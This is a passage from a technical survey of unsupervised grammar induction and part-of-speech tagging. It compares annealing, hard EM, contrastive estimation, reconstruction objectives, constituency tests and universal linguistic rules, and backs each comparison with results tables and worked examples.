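where H(q) is the entropy of the guesses, which is highest when all structures are equally probable. When β is small, the entropy dominates and the objective has a single peak, so the start hardly matters. As β rises, the likelihood takes over, and each stage starts from the parameters found in the previous one. A better peak can still appear somewhere else along the way, so the method may miss the global optimum.

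Smith and Eisner first repeated Merialdo's experiment on the *Wall Street Journal*, with a full dictionary and a nearly uniform starting point. Annealing raised test accuracy from 82.1% to 84.0% but did not improve the likelihood. Its cross-entropy on the training text was 9.138 bits per word, against 9.136 for EM. EM therefore fit the 1.1 million words better by about 2,000 bits in total, although it tagged less accurately.

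They suggest that annealing helped because its final model spread probability more evenly across the tags and therefore overfitted less. When they divided the corpus into ten parts, however, annealing had better test likelihood on all ten but better test accuracy on only three, so the improvement on the full corpus may not be typical.

For parsing, they used Klein and Manning's 2002 constituent-context model and their own variant that accounts for phrase length. They tried a uniform starting point and the one Klein and Manning had used, which builds trees by splitting a sentence at a random point and then splitting each part again.

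Since ordinary annealing ignores its start, Smith and Eisner developed "skewed" annealing to make use of a good one. If p₀(y) is the initial guess about the trees, the E-step becomes

q(y) ∝ p(x, y; θ)^β × p₀(y)^(1 − β)

so the search begins at p₀ and gradually loses its influence. In the table, lower cross-entropy means higher likelihood, but the values are comparable only within the same model.

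| Start | Search | Original model: cross-entropy | F1 | Variant: cross-entropy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | EM | 103.1654 | 52.3 | 84.8106 | 49.2 |
| Uniform | Annealing | 103.1542 | 47.1 | 84.7899 | 34.9 |
| Random splits | EM | 103.1951 | 66.7 | 84.8049 | 67.1 |
| Random splits | Skewed annealing | 103.1651 | 53.6 | 84.7940 | 68.0 |

Annealing reached a higher likelihood in all four comparisons, but F1 fell in three of them. With the original model, the run with the lowest likelihood produced by far the best trees. Klein and Manning's good result with this model therefore depended on EM stopping near a good starting point, at an optimum with relatively low likelihood. If they had used a better optimizer, they might have concluded that the model did not work.

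The small improvement in the last row was fairly stable. When Smith and Eisner left out a different tenth of the corpus each time, skewed annealing beat EM on the variant in all ten runs, with an average F1 of 68.1 against 67.2. In tagging, skewed annealing had no clear advantage over EM when the starting point came from annotated text. Accuracy still declined during training, as in Merialdo's runs.

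### A preference for short links

Klein and Manning's 2004 results with the DMV also depended on the starting point. They began with trees in which a head is more likely to take nearby words as dependents. The trained DMV reached 43.2% directed accuracy in English, 40.0% in German and 42.5% in Chinese, again on sentences of up to ten words. When Smith began with all trees equally probable, EM reached only 22.7% in English. The likelihood has no built-in preference for short links, so Klein and Manning supplied that preference through their starting point.

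Small details of the starting point also matter. Klein and Manning had not published all of theirs, so Spitkovsky, Alshawi and Jurafsky had to reconstruct some in *From Baby Steps to Leapfrog*. They gave a possible dependent d words away from the head a weight of 1/(d + 2), which is 1/3 for a neighbor and 1/6 for a word four positions away. With the same model and algorithm as Klein and Manning, they reached 54.5% on the English sentences, 11 points above the published score. They suspected that their starting point and stopping rule differed from the originals.

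Smith and Eisner (2006), in *Annealing Structural Bias in Multilingual Weighted Grammar Induction*, kept the preference for short links during training instead of using it only at the start. They multiplied the probability of each tree by a factor that depends on the total length of its links:

p′(x, y) ∝ p(x, y; θ) × e^(δ × total length)

A negative δ penalizes long links. In "Factory payrolls fell in September", the correct tree has four links, each between neighboring words, so the total length is 4. Attaching "Factory" to "fell" instead would make it 5. With δ = −0.4, the wrong tree loses a third of its weight relative to the correct one.

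Smith and Eisner tried a fixed δ and also "structural annealing", which starts with a negative δ and raises it in small steps, running EM to convergence at each step. The table gives F1 on directed links, which is nearly the same as directed accuracy here.

| Language | EM | Fixed δ | Annealed δ | Final δ after annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 54.4 | 61.3 | 70.0 | 0.4 |
| English | 41.6 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 0.3 |
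| Bulgarian | 45.6 | 49.2 | 58.3 | 0.2 |
| Mandarin | 50.0 | 51.1 | 58.0 | 0.2 |
| Turkish | 48.0 | 62.3 | 62.4 | −0.15 |
| Portuguese | 42.3 | 50.4 | 50.2 | −0.1 |

Both methods improve on EM in every language, but neither is always better than the other. Smith reports that always branching to the left gives 61.8% on Turkish, which makes the Turkish result less impressive.

The method does more than improve the search for high likelihood. The objective is the likelihood only when δ = 0, and none of the six annealed models finished training at that value. Four finished with a positive δ, which favors long links. Smith and Eisner explain that the early stages create too strong a preference for short links, which later training has to correct by favoring long ones.

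The schedule also depended on annotated text. Smith and Eisner used about 500 annotated sentences in each language to choose the initial δ, the amount of smoothing and the stopping point, which they say "matters tremendously". Choosing by likelihood instead could work very badly. Among their German models trained by ordinary EM, the one that gave unannotated sentences the highest likelihood scored 19.8%, the worst of all, while the one chosen using annotated sentences scored 54.4%.

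In another version, Smith and Eisner allowed a sentence to consist of several separate trees. Training favored many small fragments at first, then gradually shifted toward fewer, larger ones. This scored between 56.5% and 68.9% across the six languages. Keeping the preference for fragments fixed gave lower scores in all six, so the gradual change itself helped here.

### Short sentences first

Training on short sentences is a simpler way to begin with short links. It also leaves EM fewer wrong trees to settle on, because the number of possible dependency trees grows rapidly with sentence length. A single word has 1 possible tree, sentences of two to five words have 2, 7, 30 and 143, and a ten-word sentence has 690,690.

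Spitkovsky and colleagues trained the DMV with a method they call "Baby Steps". They began with one-word sentences, where the only possible tree is correct, and used the result to start training on sentences of one or two words. They continued in this way up to 45 words. Carroll and Charniak had also processed short sentences first, but their program used them to decide which rules to keep.

Baby Steps does not need to start from a preference for short links. Its only built-in guidance is the assumption that shorter sentences are easier. A second method, "Less is More", starts from the short-link preference and trains only on sentences of up to 15 words. "Leapfrog" combines trees from both methods at the 15-word limit, then trains briefly on sentences of up to 15, 30 and 45 words. The table gives directed accuracy on the treebank's standard test section, which contains sentences of all lengths.

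| Method | Longest training sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Short-link start, ordinary EM | 45 words | 31.5% |
| Baby Steps | 45 words | 39.4% |
| Less is More | 15 words | 44.1% |
| Leapfrog | 45 words | 45.0% |

With the short-link start, removing the two thirds of training sentences that were longer than 15 words raised accuracy by 12.6 points. Spitkovsky and colleagues chose this limit without using annotated data, by finding the point in Baby Steps where adding longer sentences no longer improved the cross-entropy much.

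This result is hard to explain if the main problem is too little text. In *Viterbi Training Improves Unsupervised Dependency Parsing*, Spitkovsky and colleagues suggest that the DMV's false independence assumptions give too much probability to unlikely structures. A long sentence has an enormous number of such structures, so together they can take much of the expected count from better ones.

Training on long sentences hurts even when EM starts from treebank counts. The run on sentences of up to 45 words lost 19.1 points. On a fixed test set, models that started from such counts and were trained with a length limit of 36 words or more did worse than one trained only on sentences of up to three words.

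### Committing to one tree

If improbable trees cause the damage, one remedy is to ignore them. Hard EM, or Viterbi training, finds the most probable tree for each sentence and counts only that one. It maximizes the joint probability of each sentence and its best tree, instead of the probability summed over all trees. De Marcken had already suggested it for grammar induction in 1995. Hard EM is also the limit of deterministic annealing as β goes to infinity.

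The phrase "DT JJ NN" illustrates why hard EM can stay closer to a good start. As before, suppose the noun initially takes both other words as dependents, with p = c = 1/2, and the adjective has a 1% chance of taking the determiner. The intended tree then has probability 0.99/16 = 0.062 and the chain has 0.01/4 = 0.0025. Ordinary EM first gives the chain 4% of the count, and this share grows to 99.8% after a few iterations. Hard EM gives the chain no count, so its probability falls to zero and the intended tree remains.

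But hard EM's objective still favors the chain, which can reach probability 1, while the intended tree can reach only 1/16. Hard EM keeps the intended tree because it gets stuck at a local optimum. If the adjective's initial chance of taking the determiner were above 20%, the chain would be more probable and hard EM would switch to it immediately.

The same difference appears on real text. Starting from treebank counts, hard EM lost at most 3.7 points of accuracy, far less than ordinary EM did. Hard EM also worked from a uniform start, reaching 44.8% on the standard test section after training on sentences of up to 15 words. When the training sentences were longer than ten words, the uniform start beat the short-link start, so hard EM depended less on a specially designed start there.

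Hard EM did poorly when trained only on very short sentences, and combining it with Baby Steps failed badly. Spitkovsky and colleagues got their best result by running ordinary EM before hard EM. They compared short-link starts built from sentences of different maximum lengths and chose the one built from sentences of up to eight words, which gave the sentences of up to 15 words the highest likelihood. From there, ordinary EM on sentences of up to 15 words reached 46.2%, compared with 44.1% for "Less is More". Hard EM on the same sentences raised this to 47.8%, and further training on sentences of up to 45 words raised it to 47.9%.

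Spitkovsky, Alshawi and Jurafsky (2011), in *Lateen EM*, developed this combination into a method that alternates between the two objectives. When one kind of EM stops improving, the other can often still make progress from the same parameters, so switching can help a stuck search continue. Switching can also move the search away from a good solution. For example, if smoothing leaves the adjective in "DT JJ NN" a 1% chance of taking the determiner as a dependent, a switch from hard to ordinary EM would replace the intended tree with the chain.

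## Repairs that replace the likelihood objective

A sentence's likelihood can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with grammar. A model can make Smith's example sentence, "Coffee can be reheated", more probable by favoring "coffee" over "granola" everywhere, without changing any tag or tree. Better search cannot correct this, so some researchers trained their models on a different objective.

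### Comparing a sentence with damaged copies

Smith and Eisner (2005), in *Contrastive Estimation*, compared each sentence x only with a set of similar sentences, most of which should be worse. They call this set the neighborhood N(x), and it includes x itself. Training maximizes

∏ over sentences x of [ p(x) / Σ over x′ in N(x) of p(x′) ]

where p(x) still sums over all hidden structures. If the neighborhood contains every possible sentence, this is ordinary likelihood.

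One neighborhood consists of the sentence and every version in which two adjacent words trade places. For "the payrolls fell", suppose an HMM tags the words as determiner, noun and verb, and multiply some invented transition probabilities for each order:

| Order | Transition probabilities | Product |
|---|---|---|
| the payrolls fell | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.1350 |
| payrolls the fell | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.0020 |
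| the fell payrolls | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.0072 |

The observed order gets 0.1350 / 0.1442, or 94% of the total. Each full probability also includes the three word probabilities, but these are the same in every row and cancel. A noun ten times rarer than "payrolls" would cut the likelihood to a tenth and leave the ratio at 94%. The ratio still depends on the tags, because if "the" and "payrolls" shared one tag, the first two orders would be equally probable and the ratio could not exceed one half.

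Other neighborhoods contain the sequences formed by deleting one word, deleting a run of words, or making either one deletion or one swap. The largest contains every sequence of the same length, so word choice matters again and the objective comes close to ordinary likelihood.

Smith and Eisner used log-linear models, whose weights do not have to add up to one. These models can easily include extra features, such as a word's suffix, but computing their likelihood requires summing over all possible sentences. Computing the contrastive ratio requires summing only over the neighborhood.

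### Tagging results by neighborhood

The table's first column gives accuracy on ambiguous words in a 96,000-word text with a full dictionary. The other two give accuracy on all words in a 24,000-word text with 17 coarse tags. In the last column, the dictionary covers only words that occur at least three times, and other words may take any tag.

| Training | Ambiguous words, full dictionary | All words, full dictionary | All words, reduced dictionary |
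|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 78.9% | 87.8% | 62.8% |
| One deletion or swap | 75.2% | 78.3% | 65.0% |
| One swap | 74.7% | 90.4% | 71.7% |
| EM | 60.9% | 78.0% | 66.5% |
| One deletion | 59.9% | – | – |
| Deletion of a run of words | 57.3% | – | – |

The deletion neighborhoods did slightly worse than EM on the larger text. Smith and Eisner explain that deleting a word often does little damage, so the model learns distinctions that have little to do with parts of speech. For example, deleting "natural" from "Natural language is a delicate thing" leaves an equally good sentence. A log-linear model can also score a sentence higher than all its shortened copies, regardless of its tags, if every word-tag weight grows by the same large factor. A penalty on large weights limits this effect, and it is unclear how much it affected the results.

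The same-length neighborhood in the first row is the closest to ordinary likelihood, yet it scored 18 points above EM on the larger text and also beat the swaps. Much of the gain over EM may therefore come from the log-linear weights, the smoothing or the optimizer rather than from contrasting good sentences with bad ones.

The swaps show a clearer advantage when the dictionary is incomplete. Their accuracy stays five points above EM's, while accuracy with the same-length neighborhood falls below EM's. Adding spelling features raises accuracy to 78.4% with the swaps and 73.2% with the same-length neighborhood. Smith and Eisner also compared the word probabilities each tagger had learned with those in the annotated text. For the ten most important tags, the same-length tagger's probabilities were closer to the annotated text, but this did not help it tag the words.

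The contrastive objective is still a poor guide to accuracy. The scores above use the amount of smoothing that gave the best objective value on unannotated text. For the swaps with spelling features and the reduced dictionary, choosing the smoothing by accuracy against the correct tags would have raised the score from 78.4% to 89.5%.

### Parsing results

Smith trained the DMV the same way, using the three starting points from his EM experiments. The table gives directed accuracy without smoothing.

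| Training | All trees equal | Strong short-link preference | Weak short-link preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 22.7% | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| One deletion | 18.3% | 39.7% | 38.3% |
| Deletion of a run of words | 18.9% | 25.6% | 21.0% |
| One swap | 39.6% | 39.8% | 28.9% |
| Several swaps that do not overlap | 42.4% | 44.7% | 38.6% |
| Same length | 34.9% | 45.5% | 37.6% |
| One deletion or swap | 35.8% | 48.6% | 57.6% |

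Deleting runs of words did worse than EM from every starting point. Deleting single words also did poorly in most cases, but combining single deletions with swaps gave the best parser. That parser had a lower average log-likelihood on held-out sentences than EM's best (at most −25.4 against −23.8), so its success did not come from finding a better optimum of the likelihood.

Contrastive training depended heavily on its starting point. From 100 random starts, training with deletions and swaps reached about the same objective value every time, but accuracy varied widely. EM usually improved a random start more than contrastive training did, though contrastive training made better use of the three designed starts.

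Some of the benefit also remains when training returns to maximizing likelihood. When Smith ran EM from the best contrastive parser, accuracy fell only from 57.6% to 55.3%. When he started from another contrastive parser, trained on deletions and up to two swaps, EM raised accuracy from 51.2% to 57.3%. Contrastive training can therefore provide a good starting point for EM.

### Wrong structures that explain word order

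The toy examples show that contrastive estimation can also score wrong structures above the intended ones. In the corpus "fish swim", "fish jump", "catch fish" and "catch birds", the intended tags give two sentences the order noun-verb and two the order verb-noun. Making one order more probable makes the other less probable, so the product of the four ratios is at most 1/16. With one tag for first words and another for second words, every swapped sentence can have probability zero, and the product is 1. This wrong solution therefore scores 16 times higher than the intended one with the swap neighborhood, compared with 2.4 times higher under likelihood. A dictionary can again rule it out, and Smith and Eisner always supplied at least a partial one.

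In the DMV's "DT JJ NN" example, the new objective reduces the wrong tree's advantage but does not remove it. If the noun takes both other words as dependents, as intended, the model gives DT JJ NN and JJ DT NN the same probability, because it ignores the order of dependents on the same side. The intended tree's ratio is therefore at most 1/2. The ratio for the chain, in which the adjective takes the determiner, can still reach 1, so the chain's advantage shrinks from a factor of 16 to a factor of 2.

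### Predicting a tag from its context

Stratos (2018), in *Mutual Information Maximization for Simple and Accurate Part-Of-Speech Induction*, trained two classifiers to agree on each word's tag. The first uses the word and its spelling, and the second uses only the two words on either side. In "had these keys in my", the first classifier gets "keys" and the second gets the other four words. Training maximizes

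H(Z) − H(q, p)

where q and p are the tag probabilities from the first and second classifiers. The cross-entropy H(q, p) is low when the context predicts the tag that the word classifier chose. On its own, this term would allow a trivial solution in which every word has the same tag. H(Z), the entropy of the tags over the whole text, prevents that by rewarding the use of many tags. The difference is a lower bound on the mutual information between a word's tag and its context.

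But rewarding H(Z) also favors the even distribution that Johnson found in EM's output. In the invented corpus of names, the context determines the tag perfectly under both the intended tags and tags that split first names from surnames. Only H(Z) differs, at 1.01 bits for the intended tags and 1.58 for the split ones, so the split tags score higher. The final tagger also uses only the word classifier, so it gives "fish" the same tag everywhere.

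### Rebuilding the sentence from its tags

Ammar, Dyer and Smith (2014), in *Conditional Random Field Autoencoders for Unsupervised Structured Prediction*, used one model to predict tags from the sentence and another to rebuild the sentence from those tags:

p(x̂ | x) = Σ over y of p(y | x) × ∏ over positions i of p(x̂ᵢ | yᵢ)

The first model can use any feature of the whole sentence, including the spelling of neighboring words. The second uses only the tag at each position to reconstruct the word's Brown cluster, one of 100 word classes learned beforehand from raw text. It reconstructs the cluster instead of the word because probabilities for thousands of rare words are hard to estimate.

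Good reconstruction does not require grammatical tags. Suppose there are only two tags and four equally common clusters, one each for determiners, nouns, verbs and prepositions. Putting any two clusters under each tag lets the second model predict the right cluster half the time, so all three pairings score the same. With more clusters, any division into equally common tags is optimal if the first model can predict it. The choice among these solutions depends on the features, the smoothing and the starting point. Ammar and colleagues took their starting point from an ordinary HMM.

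### Keeping likelihood and changing the parameters

Berg-Kirkpatrick, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues (2010), in *Painless Unsupervised Learning with Features*, offer a useful comparison, because they added features without giving up likelihood. Each probability in their HMM comes from a small logistic regression:

p(x | y) = exp(λ · g(x, y)) / Σ over words x′ of exp(λ · g(x′, y))

Here g lists features of a word and tag, such as "ends in -ed and has tag 3", and λ holds their weights. EM still applies, but the M-step adjusts λ by gradient ascent. Evidence that "jumped" has tag 3 now also makes that tag more likely to produce "walked". As with the neural PCFG, the best attainable likelihood need not change if g also includes a separate feature for every word-tag pair and there is no penalty on the weights.

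Stratos compared all these methods. The first column of the table shows results on the *Wall Street Journal* with 45 tags, and the other columns show averages over seven languages with 12 tags. V-measure is an entropy-based score that penalizes both mixing several tags in one state and splitting one tag among several states.

| Method | Many-to-1, English | Many-to-1, seven languages | V-measure, seven languages |
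|---|---|---|---|
| Tag-context information | 78.1 | 67.9 | 50.4 |
| Reconstruction | – | 62.8 | 43.5 |
| Likelihood with features | 74.9 | 62.3 | 38.8 |
| Likelihood without features | 62.6 | 44.7 | 10.8 |

On English, adding features to the ordinary HMM closes 12.3 of the 15.5 points between it and Stratos's tagger. When Stratos removed the spelling information from his best model, its accuracy fell from 80.1% to 65.6%, three points above the ordinary HMM. The reconstruction model beats the featured HMM by half a point on many-to-1 accuracy and by more on V-measure, but it also uses richer features and the Brown clusters. Most of the improvement in these comparisons therefore seems to come from assuming that words with similar spellings belong to the same category, an assumption that can be combined with any of the objectives.

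Optimization matters here too. Stratos also trained his two classifiers on a closely related objective, the mutual information between their predictions, and accuracy was only 48.8%. He showed that estimating this objective from small batches of text gives misleading gradients, and that training increased it effectively only when the batches were very large.

### Replacing a phrase with "it"

For parse trees, linguists have more direct tests. In "by midday, the London market was in full retreat", replacing "the London market" with "it" leaves a grammatical sentence, which is evidence that the three words form a phrase. Cao, Kitaev and Klein (2020), in *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests*, automated eight such tests. Three replace the words with "it", "ones" or "did so", and the others move them, join them to a copy of themselves with "and", or build a sentence such as "it was the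 London market that…".

To judge the results, they started with RoBERTa, a neural network already trained to predict missing words. They trained it further to tell five million real news sentences from damaged ones, using shuffled, swapped and deleted words much as contrastive estimation does. A stretch of words s in a sentence x then gets the score

score(s) = average over tests c of g(c(x, s))

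where g is the network's probability that the altered sentence is genuine. The parser chooses the binary tree whose phrases have the highest total score.

This gave an F1 of 48.2, about nine points above right-branching trees. Cao and colleagues then repeatedly parsed a batch of sentences with the network and trained it to raise the scores of the phrases in those parses and lower those of all others. Like hard EM, this treats the model's current trees as correct. Average F1 rose to 62.8.

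The second stage rewards agreement between the scores and the trees, but wrong trees can also agree with the scores. When Cao and colleagues applied it to a parser with random initial scores and no constituency tests, F1 went from 11.95 to 12.33. The tests also lost some of their original meaning during this training. The "did so" test is meant for verb phrases, but the share of prepositional phrases that passed it rose from 17% to 73%.

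Some wrong phrases legitimately pass the tests. In "they argue in letters to the agency that…", one can move "in letters" to the front, although the full phrase is "in letters to the agency". Training the network to judge grammar more accurately does not necessarily fix this. A version trained on linguists' judgments matched such judgments far more closely, but before the second stage it parsed about six points worse, probably because the sentences produced by failed tests look more like randomly damaged sentences than like textbook errors.

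Cao and colleagues also returned to predicting text, using their trees to initialize a neural language model that builds a tree as it generates each sentence and doesn't make a PCFG's independence assumptions. After they trained it on raw text alone, average F1 rose from 62.8 to 67.9. In the best run, wrong groupings of a pronoun with its verb, as in "[they 're] squaring off", fell by 81%, but groupings like "socially [responsible companies]" rose by 47%. Predicting text can evidently improve trees if the model is flexible enough and starts from fairly good ones.

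The eight tests work only for English. Chen, Bollegala and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Parsing by Searching for Frequent Word Sequences among Sentences*, had the language model GPT-3.5 reword each sentence and scored every sequence of words by the share of rewordings that contained it. SemInfo develops the same idea into a training objective. Chen and colleagues' simpler score beat the best earlier parser in eight of ten languages. Its F1 was 48.7 against 39.8 on Chinese, but 52.9 against 57.7 on English. The method needs no handwritten templates for each language but, like SemInfo, relies on instructions that resemble linguists' tests.

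## Repairs by universal rules of grammar

In most languages, verbs take nouns as dependents and nouns take adjectives. Naseem, Chen and colleagues (2010) wrote down 13 such rules in *Using Universal Linguistic Knowledge to Guide Grammar Induction* and required a model's trees to follow them most of the time.

| Head | Dependents that match a rule |
|---|---|
| ROOT | verb, auxiliary |
| Verb | noun, pronoun, adverb, verb |
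| Auxiliary | verb |
| Noun | noun, adjective, article, numeral |
| Preposition | noun |
| Adjective | adverb |

The rules don't specify word order, so the same list works whether adjectives come before or after nouns. The list is incomplete. In "Factory payrolls fell in September", four of the five links match a rule, but the link from "fell" to "in" does not. Across the six languages that Naseem and colleagues studied, an average of 63% of the annotated links match a rule.

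### How the rules enter training

Naseem and colleagues' model builds trees much as the DMV does, but it also generates the words and can split each tag into subtypes. They trained it with the method that Graça and colleagues had used to limit the number of tags per word, but the constraint now requires at least 80% of all links, on average, to match a rule. The guesses about the trees become

q(y) ∝ p(y | x) × e^(λ × number of matching links in y)

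where λ is just large enough to reach 80%. The average covers the whole corpus, so a single sentence can break the rules.

Klein and Manning reported that the DMV tends to make determiners the heads of German nouns. Suppose a DMV makes the same mistake in "the payrolls fell" and gives the wrong tree a probability of 80%. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that this sentence is the whole corpus and that the two trees below are the only candidates.

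| | Determiner as head | Noun as head |
|---|---|---|
| Links | ROOT → fell, fell → the, the → payrolls | ROOT → fell, fell → payrolls, payrolls → the |
| Matching links | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Model's own guess | 80% | 20% |
| Constrained guess | 30% | 70% |
| Model's guess after the M-step | 7% | 93% |
| The same without the constraint | 98% | 2% |

At first, 1.4 links match on average, or 47%. Reaching 80% requires λ = 1.12, which multiplies a tree's weight by about three for each matching link. The correct tree has two more matching links than the wrong one, so its weight relative to the wrong tree rises by a factor of 9.3.

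The M-step then re-estimates the model from the constrained guesses. The two trees differ in three choices: which word "fell" takes as its dependent, whether the noun takes a dependent on its left, and whether the determiner takes one on its right. In each choice, the correct tree's option now has probability 0.7 and the other tree's has 0.3, so the odds for the correct tree are 0.7³ to 0.3³. This meets the 80% requirement without λ.

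Either tree can give this sentence a probability of 1, so here the rules only break a tie. On real text, they could also override the likelihood when it is higher for the wrong trees, or steer the search away from a poor local optimum. Naseem and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results don't show which of these effects mattered most.

### Accuracy in six languages

The experiments used hand-annotated tags and sentences of up to ten words. The scores are directed accuracy.

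| Language | DMV | With rules | With rules and split tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 47.1% | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Danish | 33.5% | 48.8% | 51.9% |
| Portuguese | 38.5% | 54.0% | 71.5% |
| Slovene | 38.5% | 50.6% | 50.9% |
| Spanish | 28.0% | 64.8% | 67.2% |
| Swedish | 45.3% | 63.3% | 62.1% |

The full model is on average 24 points more accurate than the DMV, though the two differ in more than the rules. For English, Naseem and colleagues also trained the full model without any rules, and its accuracy was 24.9%. The rules therefore added 47 points to this model, but they would probably add less to a better one, since Headden, Johnson and McClosky had already reached 68.8% on English without such rules.

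Another experiment with English separates what the rules contribute from what the model learns from text. Michael Collins had designed a short set of English-specific rules that build a complete tree without training. For example, the first verb or modal is the head of the sentence, and the last word of a simple noun phrase is its head.

| Method | Up to 10 words | Up to 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Universal rules, with training | 71.9% | 50.4% |
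| English rules, no training | 70.0% | 62.6% |
| English rules, with training | 73.8% | 66.1% |

Training on text raised the English rules' score by less than four points. The universal rules did nearly as well as the English rules on short sentences but fell far behind on longer ones, a gap Naseem and colleagues attribute to constructions specific to English.

### Removing rules and changing the required share

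Naseem and colleagues then removed one rule at a time. The table lists the four most damaging removals in each language and gives, in parentheses, the share of annotated links that match each removed rule.

| Removed rule | Points lost, English | Points lost, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Preposition → noun | 10.9 (5.1%) | 13.8 (8.2%) |
| Verb → noun | 10.5 (14.8%) | 5.4 (12.9%) |
| Noun → noun | 7.5 (10.7%) | 4.7 (2.0%) |
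| Noun → article | 7.2 (8.5%) | – |
| ROOT → verb | – | 1.8 (12.3%) |

The preposition rule covers 5.1% of the English links, but removing it lowers accuracy by more than twice that many percentage points. If a noun becomes the head of its preposition, both words have the wrong head, so reversing every such pair would lower accuracy by about ten points.

Naseem and colleagues conclude that some rules are harder to learn from text than others, regardless of how common they are. The test may exaggerate the difficulty, because after a rule was removed, the remaining rules apparently still had to cover 80% of the links. If so, without the rule linking prepositions to nouns, each such link counted against the target, and the target favored attaching the noun to a verb or another noun instead.

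The required share needs little tuning, since any value from 75% to 90% gave an accuracy within 2.5 points of the best, both in English and on average. Setting it to each language's true share (70% in English) worked less well than setting it to 80%. One possible reason is that a link can match a rule and still be wrong, as when a verb is linked to the wrong noun, so bad trees may satisfy a lower target. The best sparsity penalties also pushed the model toward more regularity than the annotation has.

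### Example words and expected links

Partial knowledge had already helped with tagging. In *Prototype-Driven Learning for Sequence Models*, Haghighi and Klein (2006) gave their tagger up to three example words for each of the 45 English tags, such as "said", "was" and "had" for past-tense verbs. The list had 116 words, for a text with 18,423 different words.

| Information given to the tagger | English | Chinese |
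|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 34.4% |
| Example words, each with a fixed tag | 68.8% | 39.0% |
| The same, plus links to similar words | 80.5% | 57.4% |

Fixing the tags of the example words did little for the rest of the vocabulary. In English, only 47.7% of the other words received the correct tag. Haghighi and Klein therefore linked each word to the examples that occur in the most similar contexts. "Reported" occurs in contexts like those of "said", so the model could learn to give the two words the same tag. This raised accuracy on the other words to 67.8%. The model still maximized likelihood, with the links added as extra features.

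Such a list can replace a much larger dictionary. With 17 coarse tags, this tagger reached 82.2%, compared with 79.5% for Smith and Eisner's contrastive tagger, whose dictionary covered 2,125 words. But the word similarities came from much more raw text, which may explain some of the advantage.

Three years later, Druck, Mann and McCallum, in *Semi-supervised Learning of Dependency Parsers using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, applied a similar idea to parsing. They told the parser how often certain pairs of tags should be linked. For example, a modal to the left of a base-form verb should always be its head, and a plural noun to the left of a past-tense verb should depend on it 75% of the time. Training minimizes

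Σ over expectations of (stated share − share the model predicts)²

plus a penalty on large weights. The likelihood of the sentences plays no part. The parser can still learn about pairs that nobody mentioned, because its features also include distance and neighboring tags.

Druck and colleagues' parser reached 61.3% on short English sentences with 20 expectations they had taken from annotated trees. It reached 53.8% with 14 expectations that people had supplied without consulting the training data, and 57.7% with six more. Naseem and colleagues later gave their own model the 20 pairs from the annotated trees but required the same share for all of them. It reached 64.9%, so separate percentages were evidently not essential.

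### Later parsers and parsing without training

Universal rules also helped quite different models. *CRF Autoencoder for Unsupervised Dependency Parsing* (Cai, Jiang and Tu, 2017) trained a parser to reconstruct each sentence from its tree, with a bonus for every link that matched one of 12 rules. On short sentences in seven languages, the bonus raised average accuracy from 40.6% to 54.3%. Accuracy rose by 25 points for Danish but only one for Basque.

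*Dependency Grammar Induction with a Neural Variational Transition-based Parser* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) reported 33.3% accuracy on short English sentences without rules, less than the 36.2% for trees that always branch left. Adding universal rules raised accuracy to 54.7%, and also using the treebank to estimate how often each rule should apply raised it to 66.7%. These estimates made a large difference in this parser, unlike in Naseem and colleagues' model.

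Martínez Alonso, Agić and colleagues (2017), in *Parsing Universal Dependencies without training*, dropped learning altogether. Their parser takes tagged words and a list of 19 permitted head-dependent pairs, and works in four steps:

1. Connect each word to every word in the sentence that could be its head.
2. Rank the words with PageRank, an algorithm developed for web pages, which favors words with many possible dependents. The first verb gets extra weight.
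3. Make the highest-ranked content word the head of the sentence, then attach the other content words in order of rank, each to the nearest permitted head already in the tree.
4. Attach function words such as determiners last, so that nothing can depend on them.

The parser uses the text as a whole only to determine whether adpositions usually come before or after nouns, and 10 to 15 sentences are enough for this. Across 32 languages, it averaged 57.5% on sentences of all lengths, compared with 63.9% for a parser trained on the treebanks of other languages. A supervised parser needed a median of about 100 annotated sentences in the target language to match the rule-based parser.

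The number of rules is a poor measure of how much they contribute. In *We can still parse using syntactic rules*, Ghaly (2026) wrote phrase-building rules for English only. His parser scored about 31% with 63 rules and about 54% with 145, while Martínez Alonso and colleagues' parser scored 53.0% on English with its 19 pairs. The test texts and tags differed, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

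### Rules written by language models

A language model could in principle supply the rules for a language that few linguists have studied. In 2025, Spencer and Kongborrirak had GPT-4o mini write a formal grammar for Moklen, a language with few written resources. They rated its dictionary entries 86 out of 100 for accuracy. However, they mainly evaluated translation and did not systematically check whether the grammar could parse sentences.

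Lam (2026), in *How Useful are LLMs for Grammar Engineering?*, did check this for Cantonese and English, using GPT-5.4 and a smaller open-weight model. Both could write plausible individual rules, but they often failed to make the rules work together, especially when one grammar had to cover several constructions. Lam's grammars are far more detailed than a list of head-dependent pairs like Naseem and colleagues', so this difficulty may matter less for such a list. Neither study used the generated rules to constrain a parser trained on raw text, so it is still unclear whether such rules could replace a linguist's list for that purpose.

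### Are the rules a form of supervision?

An obvious objection is that people who already know the answer wrote these rules. Annotation also played a less visible part, since Naseem and colleagues used English trees to choose the 80% requirement. Haghighi and Klein took their example words from tagged text, which they argued made the experiment repeatable and avoided tuning the list by hand.

The rules also follow each treebank's conventions. Naseem and colleagues make a preposition the head of its noun and an auxiliary the head of its verb, while Martínez Alonso and colleagues make the noun and the verb the heads. Some of the gain therefore comes from giving the parser the treebank's conventions.

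Druck and colleagues reply that methods called unsupervised also contain prior knowledge, but less explicitly. The DMV, for example, needed a carefully chosen starting point. Smith's structural annealing reached 66.7% on short English sentences with its best combination of schedule and starting point, but 32.5% with its worst. A linguist can read and correct a list of expected links much more easily than an annealing schedule. Haghighi and Klein similarly argue that avoiding labelled data does not necessarily minimize total effort, because designing a model that finds the desired structure by itself takes rare expertise.

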